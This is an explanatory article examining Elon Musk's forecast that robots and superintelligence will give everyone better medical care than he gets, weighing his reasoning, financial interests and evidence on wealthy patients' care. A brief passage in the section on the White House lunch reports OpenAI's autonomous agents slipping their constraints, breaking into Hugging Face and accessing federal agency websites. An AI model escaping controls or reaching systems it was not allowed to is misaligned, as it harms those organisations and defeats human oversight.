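# Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence will give everyone better medical care than he gets

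## What did Musk say at the White House?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and his companies also develop humanoid robots and artificial intelligence (AI). On September 29, 2026, outside the West Wing of the White House, he told reporters that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Musk gave no date, so his forecast can't be checked like a claim about the present, but we can examine how much of what it needs already exists: software that diagnoses and advises better than doctors, robots that can operate and nurse, treatments that no patient can get today, and some way of bringing all this to more than eight billion people. Press accounts differ on some details of what he said and the setting.

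### The lunch, the order and the accord

Musk had come to Washington for President Donald Trump's lunch for technology executives and officials. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported 31 guests. They included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

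At the time of the lunch, voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down. OpenAI's autonomous systems had slipped out of their constraints several times since July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The weekend before the lunch, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies. Amodei had called for slower development, and Musk had quickly endorsed the call, according to James (2026), in *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges ‘Tremendous Self-Policing’ Among ‘Super Intelligence’ Companies*. Musk spoke that afternoon about a wonderful future, but he had recently backed this slowdown for the sake of safety. Trump dismissed the worst fears about AI as a hoax and said he trusted the companies to police themselves.

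On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the rule covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Trump had tried out the name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. He said he was dropping the old name because the technology is "not artificial".

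The order changed the term "AI" to "SI" but for now kept the definition already in US law. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, or until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress.

The executives also signed an accord, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, described as separate from the order. Stanciuc lists the signers as Trump, Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk, who signed for his AI company, xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, external audits and oversight of advanced models, according to Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." The accord does not cover medical care, and the companies made no promise matching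 Musk's own forecast about it.

Trump and several of the guests then took questions outside the West Wing for about 32 minutes. Musk spoke 294 words in 94 seconds, according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a timed transcript of the session. Trump did most of the talking, and two of his early remarks probably shaped what Musk said later. The first question was about AI agents that commit crimes, and Trump interrupted to say, "It's not AI, it's SI." When another reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, Trump replied that a good actor could do a great deal in medicine, where people were already "coming up with medical solutions that are incredible".

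### Musk's remarks in order

Musk opened with the good that AI could do, but he had used the old name, so he corrected himself: "or SI, pardon me". Someone nearby then supplied the full word, "Superintelligence", according to Stanciuc's *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (2026). IBTimes UK ran a story about the slip, *Elon Musk Corrects Himself From AI to SI* (2026).

He went on to say that "by far the most likely outcome" was an "age of abundance", in which people would have a universal high income rather than just a universal basic income. A basic income is a regular cash payment large enough to guarantee everyone a minimum living standard. Under Musk's version, as Hilotin (2026) explained in *Elon Musk*, AI and robots would produce so many more goods and services that the economy could give everybody a much higher standard of living. Musk has used the phrase since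 at least 2023, when he put it to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He did not explain at the time how the two kinds of income differ, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. The phrase describes a result without specifying who would pay whom, or whether anyone would pay at all. Economists also disagree about whether AI will bring such abundance. Kanchwala cites Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to add only about 1 percent to the economy by 2035.

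Musk then gave medical care as an example of what abundance would bring. He said that people speak about medical benefits and that the subject perhaps deserved a few more words. "When you have robots and you have superintelligence," he continued, "it means that everyone in the world can have better medical care." He was comparing it with the care of "anyone here, including me." He added, "And wouldn't that be wonderful?"

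"Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out.

"Well, jobs are going to change," Musk replied. "Jobs have always changed." As an example, he said that "computer" was once an occupation, and that whole buildings of people calculated things like bank interest by hand. Digital computers took over that work, and Musk doubted that anyone wanted it back. He expected "an evolution of roles". Citing Trump, he said that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was tremendous. He ended by returning to the most likely outcome, which he called incredibly beneficial and a future that people would want if they could see it.

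Musk's reply answers only part of the reporter's objection. If new occupations replace the old ones, as they did when machines replaced human computers, most people will still have jobs. But the reporter had asked about people without jobs, and Musk did not say how they would get the care. The question is especially important in the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer.

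The sentence on medical care is well attested. Stanciuc and Hilotin print it in the same words, and so does Mark (2026) in *Elon wants f\*\*king socialism*, a blog entry that copies a post by the commentator Nick Sortor on the social network X. A fourth version, by the Substack user Sri (2026), accompanies a different clip from X and has "that means" instead of "it means", which doesn't change the sense. The accounts differ more on the reporter. Stanciuc puts the interruption directly after "including me", and Sri puts it after "wouldn't that be wonderful?". Sortor's post leaves the reporter out, so Musk seems to move on to jobs unprompted. That post is the longest version of his remarks in wide circulation, at a little over 200 words, but it lacks nearly a third of the 294 words Roll Call counted in the session, including the slip over the name. Kanchwala's article links to Sortor's post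 and quotes Musk with the same capital letters that Sortor used for emphasis ("AGE OF ABUNDANCE"), so it isn't independent evidence of the wording.

Stanciuc wrongly reports Musk as saying that being in front of a computer used to be a job. In both transcriptions, he says that *being* a computer used to be a job. The error reverses his example, because sitting in front of a computer is the kind of work people now fear losing to AI, while the job he meant disappeared decades ago.

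The headlines depart further from what Musk said. Stanciuc's, which includes the words "than Elon Musk gets", uses the slip over the name from the start of his remarks as the subject of the later sentence about medical care. A reader would conclude that Musk credited AI alone with the better care. Puri's headline also credits AI alone, and replaces "anyone here, including me" with "billionaires". In Musk's sentence, the condition for better care lists robots first and superintelligence second. The difference matters in practice because software can read a scan or suggest a drug, but a person or machine still has to draw blood, set bones and turn patients over in bed. Musk also has a commercial interest in both technologies. xAI builds AI models, and Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, which he has said could eventually perform surgery.

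### What the sentence asserts

Musk's sentence is a conditional. He said "when you have" rather than "if you have", so he assumed that the machines will arrive, but he promised nothing about the time before they do. The claim could fail because the robots or the superintelligence never arrive, or because they arrive and better care for everyone doesn't follow. At the White House, Musk gave no argument that better care would follow beyond the words "it means that". He gave his reasons in earlier interviews.

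"Everyone in the world" is a very demanding standard. It includes people who now live days from a hospital, and a system that served nine out of ten people would still fall well short of it.

Musk said that everyone "can have" the care, which is a weaker claim than saying that everyone will have it. He could have meant only that the technology would be capable of treating anyone, in which case a single superb robotic clinic that others could copy would nearly prove him right. He could also have meant that each person could actually get the care, which would depend on price, supply and law as well. The second reading is more natural, because Musk asked whether it wouldn't be wonderful, and treatment that most people cannot get would not be very wonderful. The reporter evidently understood him that way too.

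Musk did not say what he meant by "better medical care," which could be a more accurate diagnosis, a shorter wait, more of a doctor's time or a safer operation. The most demanding measure is the patient's outcome, such as survival, recovery or complications. A machine can diagnose diseases more accurately than doctors without any patient living longer as a result, so evidence about diagnosis supports only part of the claim.

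Musk was standing outdoors among a sitting president, the Speaker of the House and the heads of some of the world's most valuable companies, so "anyone here" stands for roughly the best care that money or office can obtain. (Kanchwala's paraphrase has "anyone in the room", which means the same thing.) He must also have meant the care these people get now, in 2026, because "everyone in the world" includes Musk, and he cannot have better care than he himself has at the time. The claim is therefore compatible with a good deal of inequality. If a poor farmer one day had better care than Musk had in 2026, the claim would be true of that farmer, even if Musk's own care had by then become much better still.

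Musk gave no date, which makes the claim very hard to refute. If it hasn't come true by 2040, its defenders can say that the robots are not good enough yet or that real superintelligence is still coming. He called the age of abundance by far the most likely outcome, but he gave no odds for the medical claim and stated it flatly as a consequence. Hilotin treats it as a forecast and notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the technology, economics or distribution at the scale Musk envisions.

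### Which superintelligence?

Musk's use of the word "superintelligence" was ambiguous because the president had just announced it as the official name for all AI. In print, writers can try to separate the two senses by using one word for the hypothetical machine and two capitalized words for the government's term, but in speech they sound identical. Transcripts of Trump's own remarks differ on the spelling. Roll Call's has "Super Intelligence", while the voice-recognition text in Christopher (2026), *Tech Execs Try Not To Laugh At Trump On White House Driveway*, has "Superintelligence" for the same moment. Journalists guessed that Musk meant the technical term and spelled it that way. No one outside the government could yet consult the text of the order, which the White House posted about three-quarters of an hour after James's report on the session went up at 4:33 that afternoon.

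If Musk meant SI in the government's sense, the SI part of his condition would already be met, and only the robots would be missing. The statute behind the order covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which is broad enough to include a program that flags suspicious X-rays. His claim would then be that AI of roughly today's kind, given good enough robot bodies, can give everyone better care than a billionaire now gets. Studies of current systems would test that quite directly.

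If he meant superintelligence in the technical sense, his claim is easier to defend but has less bearing on the present. An AI far better than the best doctors and medical researchers at nearly everything would, almost by definition, be very good at medicine. The remaining doubts would be whether anyone will build such a system, and whether everyone would get what intelligence alone can't supply, such as hands-on care, hospital beds, drugs and money. Studies of today's AI would show how much progress medicine has made toward that point, but they couldn't settle whether he is right.

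The technical sense fits his words better. He said "when you have," which is an odd way to talk about something people already use every day, and the abundance he had just described is clearly in the future. But he had apologized moments earlier for using the old name, and a bystander had just prompted him with the new one, so he may have been following the president's usage.

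## Why does Musk think machines will give everyone better care?

Musk had predicted better medical care for everyone several times before he did so at the White House. He gave his reasons most fully in January 2026 on *Moonshots*, the podcast of Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who trained as a doctor. He argued that great surgeons are rare and that robots could soon outnumber them. Over the following months, he changed the standard of comparison and stopped saying when the better care would arrive.

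### From the president's care to nearly all diseases

Some of Musk's 2025 posts were about software alone. On August 7, he wrote on X that "AI is already better than most doctors" and would become far better, according to Basenor's *Elon Musk: Your Future Doctor Will Be AI* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. In another post that year, which Tribuna's *Elon Musk redefine la salud* (2026) quotes in Spanish, he predicted that AI would soon surpass doctors and lawyers by a wide margin, and eventually all humans at almost everything.

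In December 2025 Musk predicted that the software and a robot would together provide care. He was replying to a post about a 44-year-old man who had died in Edmonton, Canada, after waiting more than eight hours in a hospital emergency room. Musk wrote that "government healthcare is like having the DMV as your doctor", referring to the American offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for their lines. "Grok and Optimus will provide incredible healthcare for all," he added, as the brokerage site Webull reported. Optimus is the robot, and Grok is xAI's language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations.

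The *Moonshots* episode came out a few weeks later. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, Diamandis asked when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk said three years "at scale", by which time there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. He then added some margin and said the robot would be better than any human in four years. He called 2026 "next year", so he must have been speaking in late 2025, which puts his three-year forecast around the end of 2028.

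Diamandis was saying that everyone would have the best medicine in the world when Musk finished his sentence, adding that they would have "medical care that is better than what the president receives right now." Later, Musk said that within five years everyone might have better care than anyone has today. Fortune's account of the podcast applies the three-year deadline to doctors as well as surgeons, although Diamandis had asked only about surgery. But Musk did agree that going to medical school was now "pointless".

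Musk spoke by video at Diamandis's Abundance Summit on March 12, 2026 (the date is from Teslarati). He said that if you have humanoid robots that are very dexterous and incredibly smart, everyone will have access to "better medical care than the richest person on Earth", according to StationLM's transcript, *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* (2026). He used nearly the same sentence at the White House six months later, but with "when" instead of "if". He added that he was "allegedly" the richest person, though he thought that sovereigns were richer. He also said that he had needed neck surgery three times because "the first two ones were done wrong", and that his back still hurt a little, and he asked, "Can AI please solve back pain?"

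Musk returned to the subject on X in the summer. Basenor took his July 25 comment to imply that the AI system that will win in medicine doesn't exist yet, or at least isn't widely known. That is hard to reconcile with his December 2025 post, in which he named Grok as the system. Tribuna reported that by late August he was again predicting that Grok and Optimus together would provide good medical care around the world. A few days later, the Kyrgyz site K-News ran the story of the three neck operations in *Илон Маск заявил, что роботы в будущем смогут лечить людей лучше врачей* (2026). In its version, Optimus will progress from "bring me a beer" to "operate on my spine". K-News didn't identify the occasion for the remarks, so it may have been repeating what he said in March.

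Musk's next major statement after the White House lunch in September came on December 3, at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Austin. He said that in any favorable scenario, which he considered the most likely kind, superintelligence would be able to deal with practically all human diseases. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва (Govorit Moskva) included that condition in *Илон Маск рассказал о возможности ИИ вылечить все болезни в будущем*. The broadcaster RT replaced it with an ellipsis in *Маск заявил о способности ИИ лечить болезни в будущем* (2026), which makes the forecast look firmer than it was. In March, Musk had put the chance of a great future at about 80 percent, perhaps more.

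Musk has compared future care with what the president, the richest person on Earth and "anyone here, including me" get, which is much the same standard in each case. His December forecast about dealing with nearly all diseases is a different kind of claim. A robot that used existing treatments more skillfully could in principle give everyone better care than the president gets, but dealing with nearly all diseases would take treatments that nobody has today. In January Musk gave three years for surgery and five for everyone's care, but the reports of his later medical forecasts contain no deadline.

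### The argument, step by step

Musk has never laid out his reasoning in order, and Diamandis supplied part of it. Put together from the podcast and the later statements, it runs like this:

1. Good doctors are scarce, take many years to train and make mistakes.
2. AI will have better medical judgment than they do.
3. Robots will supply the hands.
4. Whatever one robot learns, all the others can use.
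5. Copies of the robot are cheap, so everyone gets the care.

Musk's conclusion follows from this argument only if all five of its claims hold. The claim that doctors are scarce is about the present. The claims about judgment, hands and shared learning are forecasts about technology, and the last claim is about economics.

Musk argues that good doctors are scarce. He told Diamandis that it takes a "super long time" to become one, that medical knowledge keeps changing and is hard to keep up with, and that doctors have limited time. Few become great surgeons. Little of this is controversial, but the argument works only if a lack of skilled people is also the main thing that keeps patients from good care. A lack of drugs, electricity or clean water limits what even a brilliant surgeon can do. Musk's response to the death in Edmonton doesn't quite fit his argument either. A long emergency room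 wait looks like a staff shortage, but he blamed government management, and a badly run hospital could use robots inefficiently too.

His neck operations support a different part of this step. Musk could presumably have hired almost any surgeon in the world, so if two operations went wrong, the cause was probably the quality of the work rather than a lack of money or access. But this is one patient's account, and the transcript doesn't identify the surgeons or describe what they did wrong. Spinal surgery can also fail to help even when the surgeon makes no error. The story shows why Musk might expect a machine to do better than his doctors, but it isn't evidence that a machine would have.

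Musk's claim about medical judgment rests on his forecasts for AI in general. On the podcast he said he expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level cognitive abilities, in 2026, and AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. In March he said that future AI would solve "everything you can possibly think of". If he is right, that would include medical judgment. But his August 2025 post claimed only that AI was better than *most* doctors, and Musk can afford to hire the best ones. To give better care than he gets, AI must outperform the best specialists with real patients, who leave out symptoms, forget which pills they take and sometimes need a physical examination for a diagnosis.

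Musk said that AI can take over anything a person does with a keyboard and mouse, but for physical work such as surgery, "you need the humanoid robots to shape atoms." He said robots would master surgery soon because three things are improving exponentially: AI software, AI chips and the robot's "electromechanical dexterity", meaning how deftly it moves. In his account, a robot's usefulness is the three multiplied together. He expects progress to accelerate further once Optimus robots build other Optimus robots, which he admitted they don't do yet.

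If software, chips and dexterity each doubled every year, their product would grow eightfold each year and 512-fold in three years. But one weak factor holds down the whole product. A robot that can't tie a suture is nearly useless as a surgeon, however clever its software. Musk also didn't explain how much "usefulness" an operation requires, so we couldn't predict when robots would be ready even if his growth rate were correct. Two months later, at the Abundance Summit, he described progress in AI differently, as a series of S-curves. After a breakthrough, he said, progress looks as if it will "go to infinity", and then it levels off until the next one. If so, his three-year forecast is a guess about when the next breakthroughs will come.

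The schedule has also become tight. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that in October 2026 Tesla put off the first customer deliveries of Optimus until late 2027, and that problems remained with its hands, durability and AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported from the shareholder meeting, in *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), that the first customers will use the robots mainly for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Optimus would then have about a year to go from factory work to outperforming the best surgeons by the end of 2028, or two years on Musk's more cautious date. To argue that a machine can surpass a human hand at surgery, Musk also points to LASIK laser eye surgery and the robot that his company Neuralink uses to place brain implants, but both involve special-purpose machines rather than humanoids.

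### What one robot learns

Diamandis made the argument from shared learning, and Musk didn't object to it. Diamandis said that a patient choosing a surgeon should above all ask how many times the surgeon has done the operation. If robots pooled their memories, he said, "every Optimus surgeon" would have seen every variation a body can present. He added that the robot could also see in infrared and ultraviolet, and wouldn't have had too much coffee or a fight with a spouse that morning. Musk replied, "Extreme precision."

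Neither of them described how the pooling would work, but the general method is common in machine learning. Each robot would record its sensor data, its movements and how the patient did afterward. Engineers would use the combined records to train a new version of the software, then send it to every robot. A human surgeon can pass on skill only slowly, to a few trainees at a time, and much of it is lost when the surgeon retires. Someone who performed 300 operations a year for 30 years would finish with 9,000. A thousand robots that each did one operation a day would reach 9,000 in nine days. The advantage would be greatest for rare conditions, which one surgeon may never encounter but a worldwide fleet would treat regularly.

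Pooled experience is the strongest part of the reasoning, because it gives robots an advantage that doctors can't match by working harder. But the robots would have to operate on some patients before they had any surgical experience to pool. Tesla's general plan for training new robots is what it calls the Optimus Academy. According to ifeng, robots there will first learn from data on humans and then practice repeatedly in simulation and in the real world. For surgery, the simulation would have to reproduce how living tissue bleeds, stretches and tears. The pooled records would also need to include outcomes, which a hospital may not know for months, and hospitals would need permission to share the records.

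Pooling has another drawback that neither man mentioned. An update that taught the robots a bad habit could put every patient in the world at risk on the same day, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. Tesla could reduce the danger by trying each update on a few robots first, but that would sacrifice some of the speed that makes shared learning attractive.

### Why everyone would get it

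Diamandis also made the economic argument most plainly. He said a robot surgeon would cost its purchase price plus electricity, and would work equally well in Zimbabwe or in villages across Africa. Musk has said that Optimus should eventually sell for between $20,000 and $30,000, less than a car, according to Tribuna. By December 2026, the cost of building one was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless two-seater, according to ifeng. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla began taking orders for that car at $29,990 in November.

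At those prices the labor would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that lasted five years would cost about $16 a day, before power and repairs. But an operation also requires anesthetics, sterile instruments, imaging, a recovery bed, and sometimes donated blood, and a cheap robot wouldn't make all of these cheap. Musk could answer that robots will eventually make and deliver the supplies too, but then better care would have to wait until robots had transformed much of the economy as well as surgery.

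Musk told Diamandis that his "best guess" was that prices would drop, because the output of goods and services would grow faster than the supply of money. Economists usually write this as P = MV/Y, where P is the general level of prices, M the amount of money, V how often each dollar changes hands in a year, and Y real output. If Y grows faster than MV, prices fall on average. But the price of a particular thing can rise even as the average falls, and someone with no income can't afford even a low price. Musk proposed that governments could simply issue people money, and said he didn't have the whole scheme "all figured out".

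Dave Blundin, the podcast's co-host, asked who will get access to the first Optimus robots that operate better than any human, when Tesla has made only 10,000 of them. Musk replied that people don't understand how many robots there will be. Diamandis recalled a forecast of 10 billion by 2040, more than one for each person alive, and Musk called this a low number. Enough robots would eventually end the shortage, but Musk didn't say how to decide who would go first before then. He also conceded that manufacturing is "very difficult".

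Low costs reach patients only if sellers pass them on. If one company owned the only robot that could operate better than the best surgeons, it could charge what a desperate patient would pay rather than what the robot cost to run. In March, Diamandis argued that many new companies would compete and drive prices down. Musk's argument that cheap copies will lead to care for everyone depends on that kind of competition, or on governments buying the care for their citizens.

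### What Musk stands to gain

Musk would profit greatly if people came to believe his forecast, and even more if it came true. He wants Optimus to make up 80 percent of Tesla's value, Fortune (2026) reported in January. The same figure came up at the December shareholder meeting as a share of Tesla's long-term revenue, according to ifeng. Musk has also called the robot an "infinite money glitch", according to Webull's account of his hopes for robotic surgery. The pay award that shareholders approved for him in 2025 sets goals for the next decade that include raising Tesla's market value from about $1.1 trillion to $8.5 trillion and deploying a million Optimus robots, according to EVwire. None of the listed goals concerns medicine, so factory robots would count toward the million as much as surgical ones.

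He also has a stake in the software. xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Musk told SpaceX employees in August that they would be Grok's "parents", because the model would train on company data. He plans to put Grok into Optimus, so a hospital that bought the robot might be buying from two of his companies. Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated this plan the day after Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". A medical robot would need a model that behaves reliably as well as knowing a great deal.

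These profits are in some tension with nearly free care. The pay award also sets a target of $400 billion in yearly earnings before interest, taxes and some other costs, and Tesla could hardly reach that by giving operations away. But it could earn a little on each of a very large number of robots. With 10 billion robots, it would need to earn $40 a year from each.

Musk's interest gives him a reason to make this forecast whether or not the evidence supports it, so the fact that he makes it should change our estimate of its truth only slightly. His confidence should also change that estimate only slightly, especially since he told Diamandis that, for quality of life, it is "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right." His dates deserve particular care, because Tesla's share price depends partly on how soon investors expect the robots.

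None of this makes the forecast false, since a robot's ability to close a wound does not depend on who owns shares in the company that makes it. Musk may also know things about Optimus that outsiders don't, and he may have built these companies because he already believed in the future he describes. Doctors have an interest too, since they could lose work to the machines. Those K-News cites against him argue that surgery requires decisions in unpredictable situations and that patients need emotional support that an algorithm can't give. Their objections need checking against the evidence as much as his forecast does.

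## How good is the care that the richest people get now?

Musk compared future care with what he and the others outside the West Wing get today. Billionaires' medical care is hard to study because they are few and their records are private. But clinics advertise what they sell to rich patients, and researchers have compared how long people live at different levels of income and wealth. Most of the rich people in those studies are far less rich than Musk, so the results are only a rough guide to the standard he set.

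### What money buys

Rich patients can buy more of a doctor's time. In concierge medicine, a patient pays a doctor an annual fee for same-day or next-day appointments, home visits and often a number to call at any hour, according to Harvard Medical School. The doctor still bills the patient's insurance for treatment. Memberships cost $2,000 to $5,000 a year on average, Fortune reported. *Concierge Medicine Is Booming. Should You Join the VIP Club?* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a family doctor in Los Angeles who sees fewer than 50 patients a year and charges $40,000 for access.

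The fees allow doctors to take fewer patients. KFF Health News' *Primary Care Disrupted* reports that MDVIP, one of the largest concierge companies, has more than 1,100 doctors and more than 390,000 patients. That is roughly 350 patients per doctor. A doctor who works 2,000 hours a year could give each patient one hour if she had 2,000 patients, more than five hours if she had 350, and 40 hours if she had 50. The number of American practices that charge membership fees rose from 1,658 in 2018 to 3,036 in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fee-based primary care on the rise*.

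Rich patients can also pay for introductions to specialists. Private Medical, a firm for the very wealthy, has relationships with more than 4,000 specialists, NBC Connecticut reported. It also vets four or five new companies a month, partly to find experimental treatments. Hospitals sell comfort along with access. Mount Sinai's *Purposefully Curated Concierge Care* offers members top specialists, a comprehensive physical, home visits and private hospital floors. Patients can also buy intensive testing on its own, and *This $25,000 Physical Is the Perfect Activity for Wealthy Hypochondriacs* (Entis, 2017) describes one of the most expensive versions. The richest can hire private nurses around the clock.

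Some of what the richest patients get is pleasant but doesn't improve their treatment. A private hospital floor, for example, doesn't make an operation safer. Attention may be the easiest part of their care for software to copy. Hindustan Times' *Want concierge medicine?* (2026) makes that case, arguing that AI can review years of a patient's history and flag risks in a way a doctor can't during a short visit.

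### Do the extras help?

The economists Adam Leive, Guy David and Molly Candon studied patients who joined a concierge practice. After a year, these patients' health spending was more than 25 percent higher than that of similar people who didn't join, but they were about as likely to die during the study, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The people who joined tended to live in richer neighborhoods and had fewer chronic illnesses, so many of them had little to gain. A doctor who answers the phone at night may also spare a patient pain and worry without prolonging their life, and the researchers could have missed a small effect on survival.

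The evidence on nursing is more mixed. *Effect of a Community-Based Nursing Intervention on Mortality* describes a randomized trial in which regular attention from nurses reduced deaths among chronically ill older people. But *Effectiveness of Case Management for 'At Risk' Patients in Primary Care*, which pooled many studies of similar help, found no significant effect on deaths. Neither tested private nurses for the rich, and a nurse has much less to do for a healthy executive than for a frail patient with heart failure.

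Frequent scans can do harm. Suppose 1,000 people who feel well get a whole-body scan, and ten of them have a dangerous hidden disease. If the scans detect nine of the ten cases but give false alarms for a tenth of the other 990 people, 108 people get alarming results, and 99 of them have nothing dangerous. Some of those 99 will have biopsies, which carry risks, before they find out.

Overdiagnosis is a different problem, in which a test finds a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Doctors often can't tell which ones these are, so they treat many patients who don't need treatment. In South Korea, clinics began adding cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid gland to routine checkups around 2000. By 2011, doctors there were diagnosing thyroid cancer at about 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from it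 had hardly changed. Overdiagnosis is hard for a patient to notice, because someone who has a harmless tumor removed survives and credits the scan.

### VIP syndrome

Doctors use the term "VIP syndrome" for the worse decisions they may make because a patient is important. The psychiatrist Walter Weintraub described such patients in 1964 as people who could put unusual pressure on hospital staff. *The recommended patient syndrome* lists excessive testing and overtreatment among its causes. *VIP syndrome in surgical oncology* (Ray and Kottu, 2025) adds that hospital managers sometimes interfere, and that doctors who treat other doctors can become too cautious about minor conditions. It is an opinion piece by two cancer surgeons and doesn't establish how often important patients are harmed.

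The best evidence on the question comes from the US military, and it mostly suggests that powerful patients get better care. *How Power Shapes Behavior* (Schwab and Singh, 2023) analyzed 1.5 million patient assignments in military emergency departments, where patients see whichever doctor is next in the queue. Among patients of the same rank, those who happened to outrank their doctor got about 2.5 percent more effort from the doctor and were 15 percent less likely to be in the hospital within the next 30 days. In the version that *Science* published the following year, the extra effort was 3.6 percent, according to Army Times (2024). But the patients who outranked their doctor also got more opioids, which are addictive, so the extra treatment may not all have been good for them.

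Power therefore seems to help patients a little on average, although it may hurt some of them. Doctors treating powerful patients gave less care to the junior patients they were seeing at the same time, who were more likely to become seriously ill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What military doctors can teach us about power in the United States* (2024). This matters for Musk's claim because one part of a billionaire's care is a place at the front of the line, which not everyone can have. Enough capable machines could eliminate the line, but until then, treating some patients sooner makes others wait longer.

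### Do richer people live longer?

The richest Americans live much longer than the poorest. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) linked 1.4 billion annual tax records to death records to estimate how long 40-year-olds at each level of income could expect to live. Men in the richest 1 percent could expect to reach 87.3, which was 14.6 years more than men in the poorest 1 percent. Women in the richest 1 percent could expect to reach 88.9, which was 10.1 years more than women in the poorest 1 percent. The researchers had data on deaths only up to age 76, so they extrapolated from there.

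However, each extra dollar was associated with a smaller gain in life expectancy. A rise in household income from $224,000 to $1.95 million a year was associated with only 0.7 to 0.9 more years of life, about the same as a rise from $14,000 to $20,000. If that pattern continues at higher incomes, billionaires can expect to live only slightly longer than other rich people.

Rich Americans also have surprisingly high death rates compared with rich Europeans. *Association between wealth and mortality in the United States and Europe* (Machado, Kyriopoulos and colleagues, 2025) followed 73,838 people aged 50 to 85 in the United States and 16 European countries for a median of ten years. Across the whole group, the wealthiest fourth had a death rate 40 percent lower than the poorest fourth, after adjustment for smoking, education, existing illness and several other factors. But the wealthiest fourth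 of Americans survived only about as well as the poorest fourth in northern and western Europe. About 80 percent of the wealthiest Americans were alive at the end of the study, compared with about 90 percent of the wealthiest northern and western Europeans, according to *The richest Americans live about as long as the poorest Europeans* (Stein, 2025).

This is hard to reconcile with Chetty and colleagues' finding that the richest 1 percent of American men outlive the average man in every other country. Part of the explanation must be that the wealthiest fourth is a much broader group than the top 1 percent. Long-running surveys can also lose track of participants who die, whereas Chetty's death counts closely match national statistics. It doesn't follow that Musk can expect to live no longer than a poor man in the Netherlands.

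Deaths from specific diseases are a better measure of medical care than total lifespan. *Comparing Health Outcomes of Privileged US Citizens* (Emanuel, Gudbranson and colleagues, 2020) compares white Americans in the highest-income counties with the average residents of other developed countries. Some of its results for the richest 5 percent of counties are below.

| Outcome | White residents of richest US counties | All of the US | Average residents of another country |
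|---|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 4.01 | 5.90 | 1.70 (Finland) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, age 65 and over | 12.4% | 13.4% | 10.2% (Norway) |
| Five-year survival, colon cancer | 67.2% | 64.9% | 70.7% (Australia) |
| Five-year survival, childhood leukemia | 92.6% | 89.5% | 95.2% (Finland) |
| Five-year survival, breast cancer | 92.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% (Australia) |

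People in the rich counties did better than Americans in general on every measure, but they beat all the comparison countries only on breast cancer. Even that result may overstate the quality of American care, because survival rates count from diagnosis. Heavy screening raises them by finding tumors earlier and by adding harmless ones to the total, whether or not anyone lives longer. People in these counties are also a weak stand-in for the very rich, since the median household income there was only about $84,000. Still, living in a rich part of the country with the world's most expensive health system did not guarantee the best available result.

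### How much of health depends on care?

The survival gap between rich and poor does not measure the difference in their medical care, because rich Americans also smoke less, exercise more and live in safer places. Illness can also make people poor, which is why Chetty and colleagues used income from two years earlier for people of working age. Gugushvili and Wiborg (2024) point out in *Wealth and mortality among late-middle-aged individuals in Norway* that personality and genes may affect both wealth and health. Brown University's *Even the richest Americans face shorter lifespans than their European counterparts* (2025) suggests diet, smoking, stress, environmental hazards and weak social safety nets as reasons why even rich Americans do worse than Europeans.

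Chetty and colleagues found little sign that access to care was the main cause of the gap. Poor Americans lived longer in areas where fewer of them smoked, but their life expectancy wasn't significantly correlated with the share of people who were uninsured. Their death rate also didn't change noticeably at 65, when they became eligible for Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. But insurance at 65 can't undo decades of untreated high blood pressure, and a comparison of areas can miss effects on individuals.

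Michael McGinnis and colleagues estimated in 2002 that shortfalls in medical care caused about 10 percent of early deaths in the United States, and behavior such as smoking and poor diet about 40 percent. The County Health Rankings, which compare American counties, long gave clinical care a weight of 20 percent. These figures are rough judgments, because causes overlap. If a smoker dies of a heart attack that a faster ambulance crew could have treated, both smoking and poor care contributed to the death.

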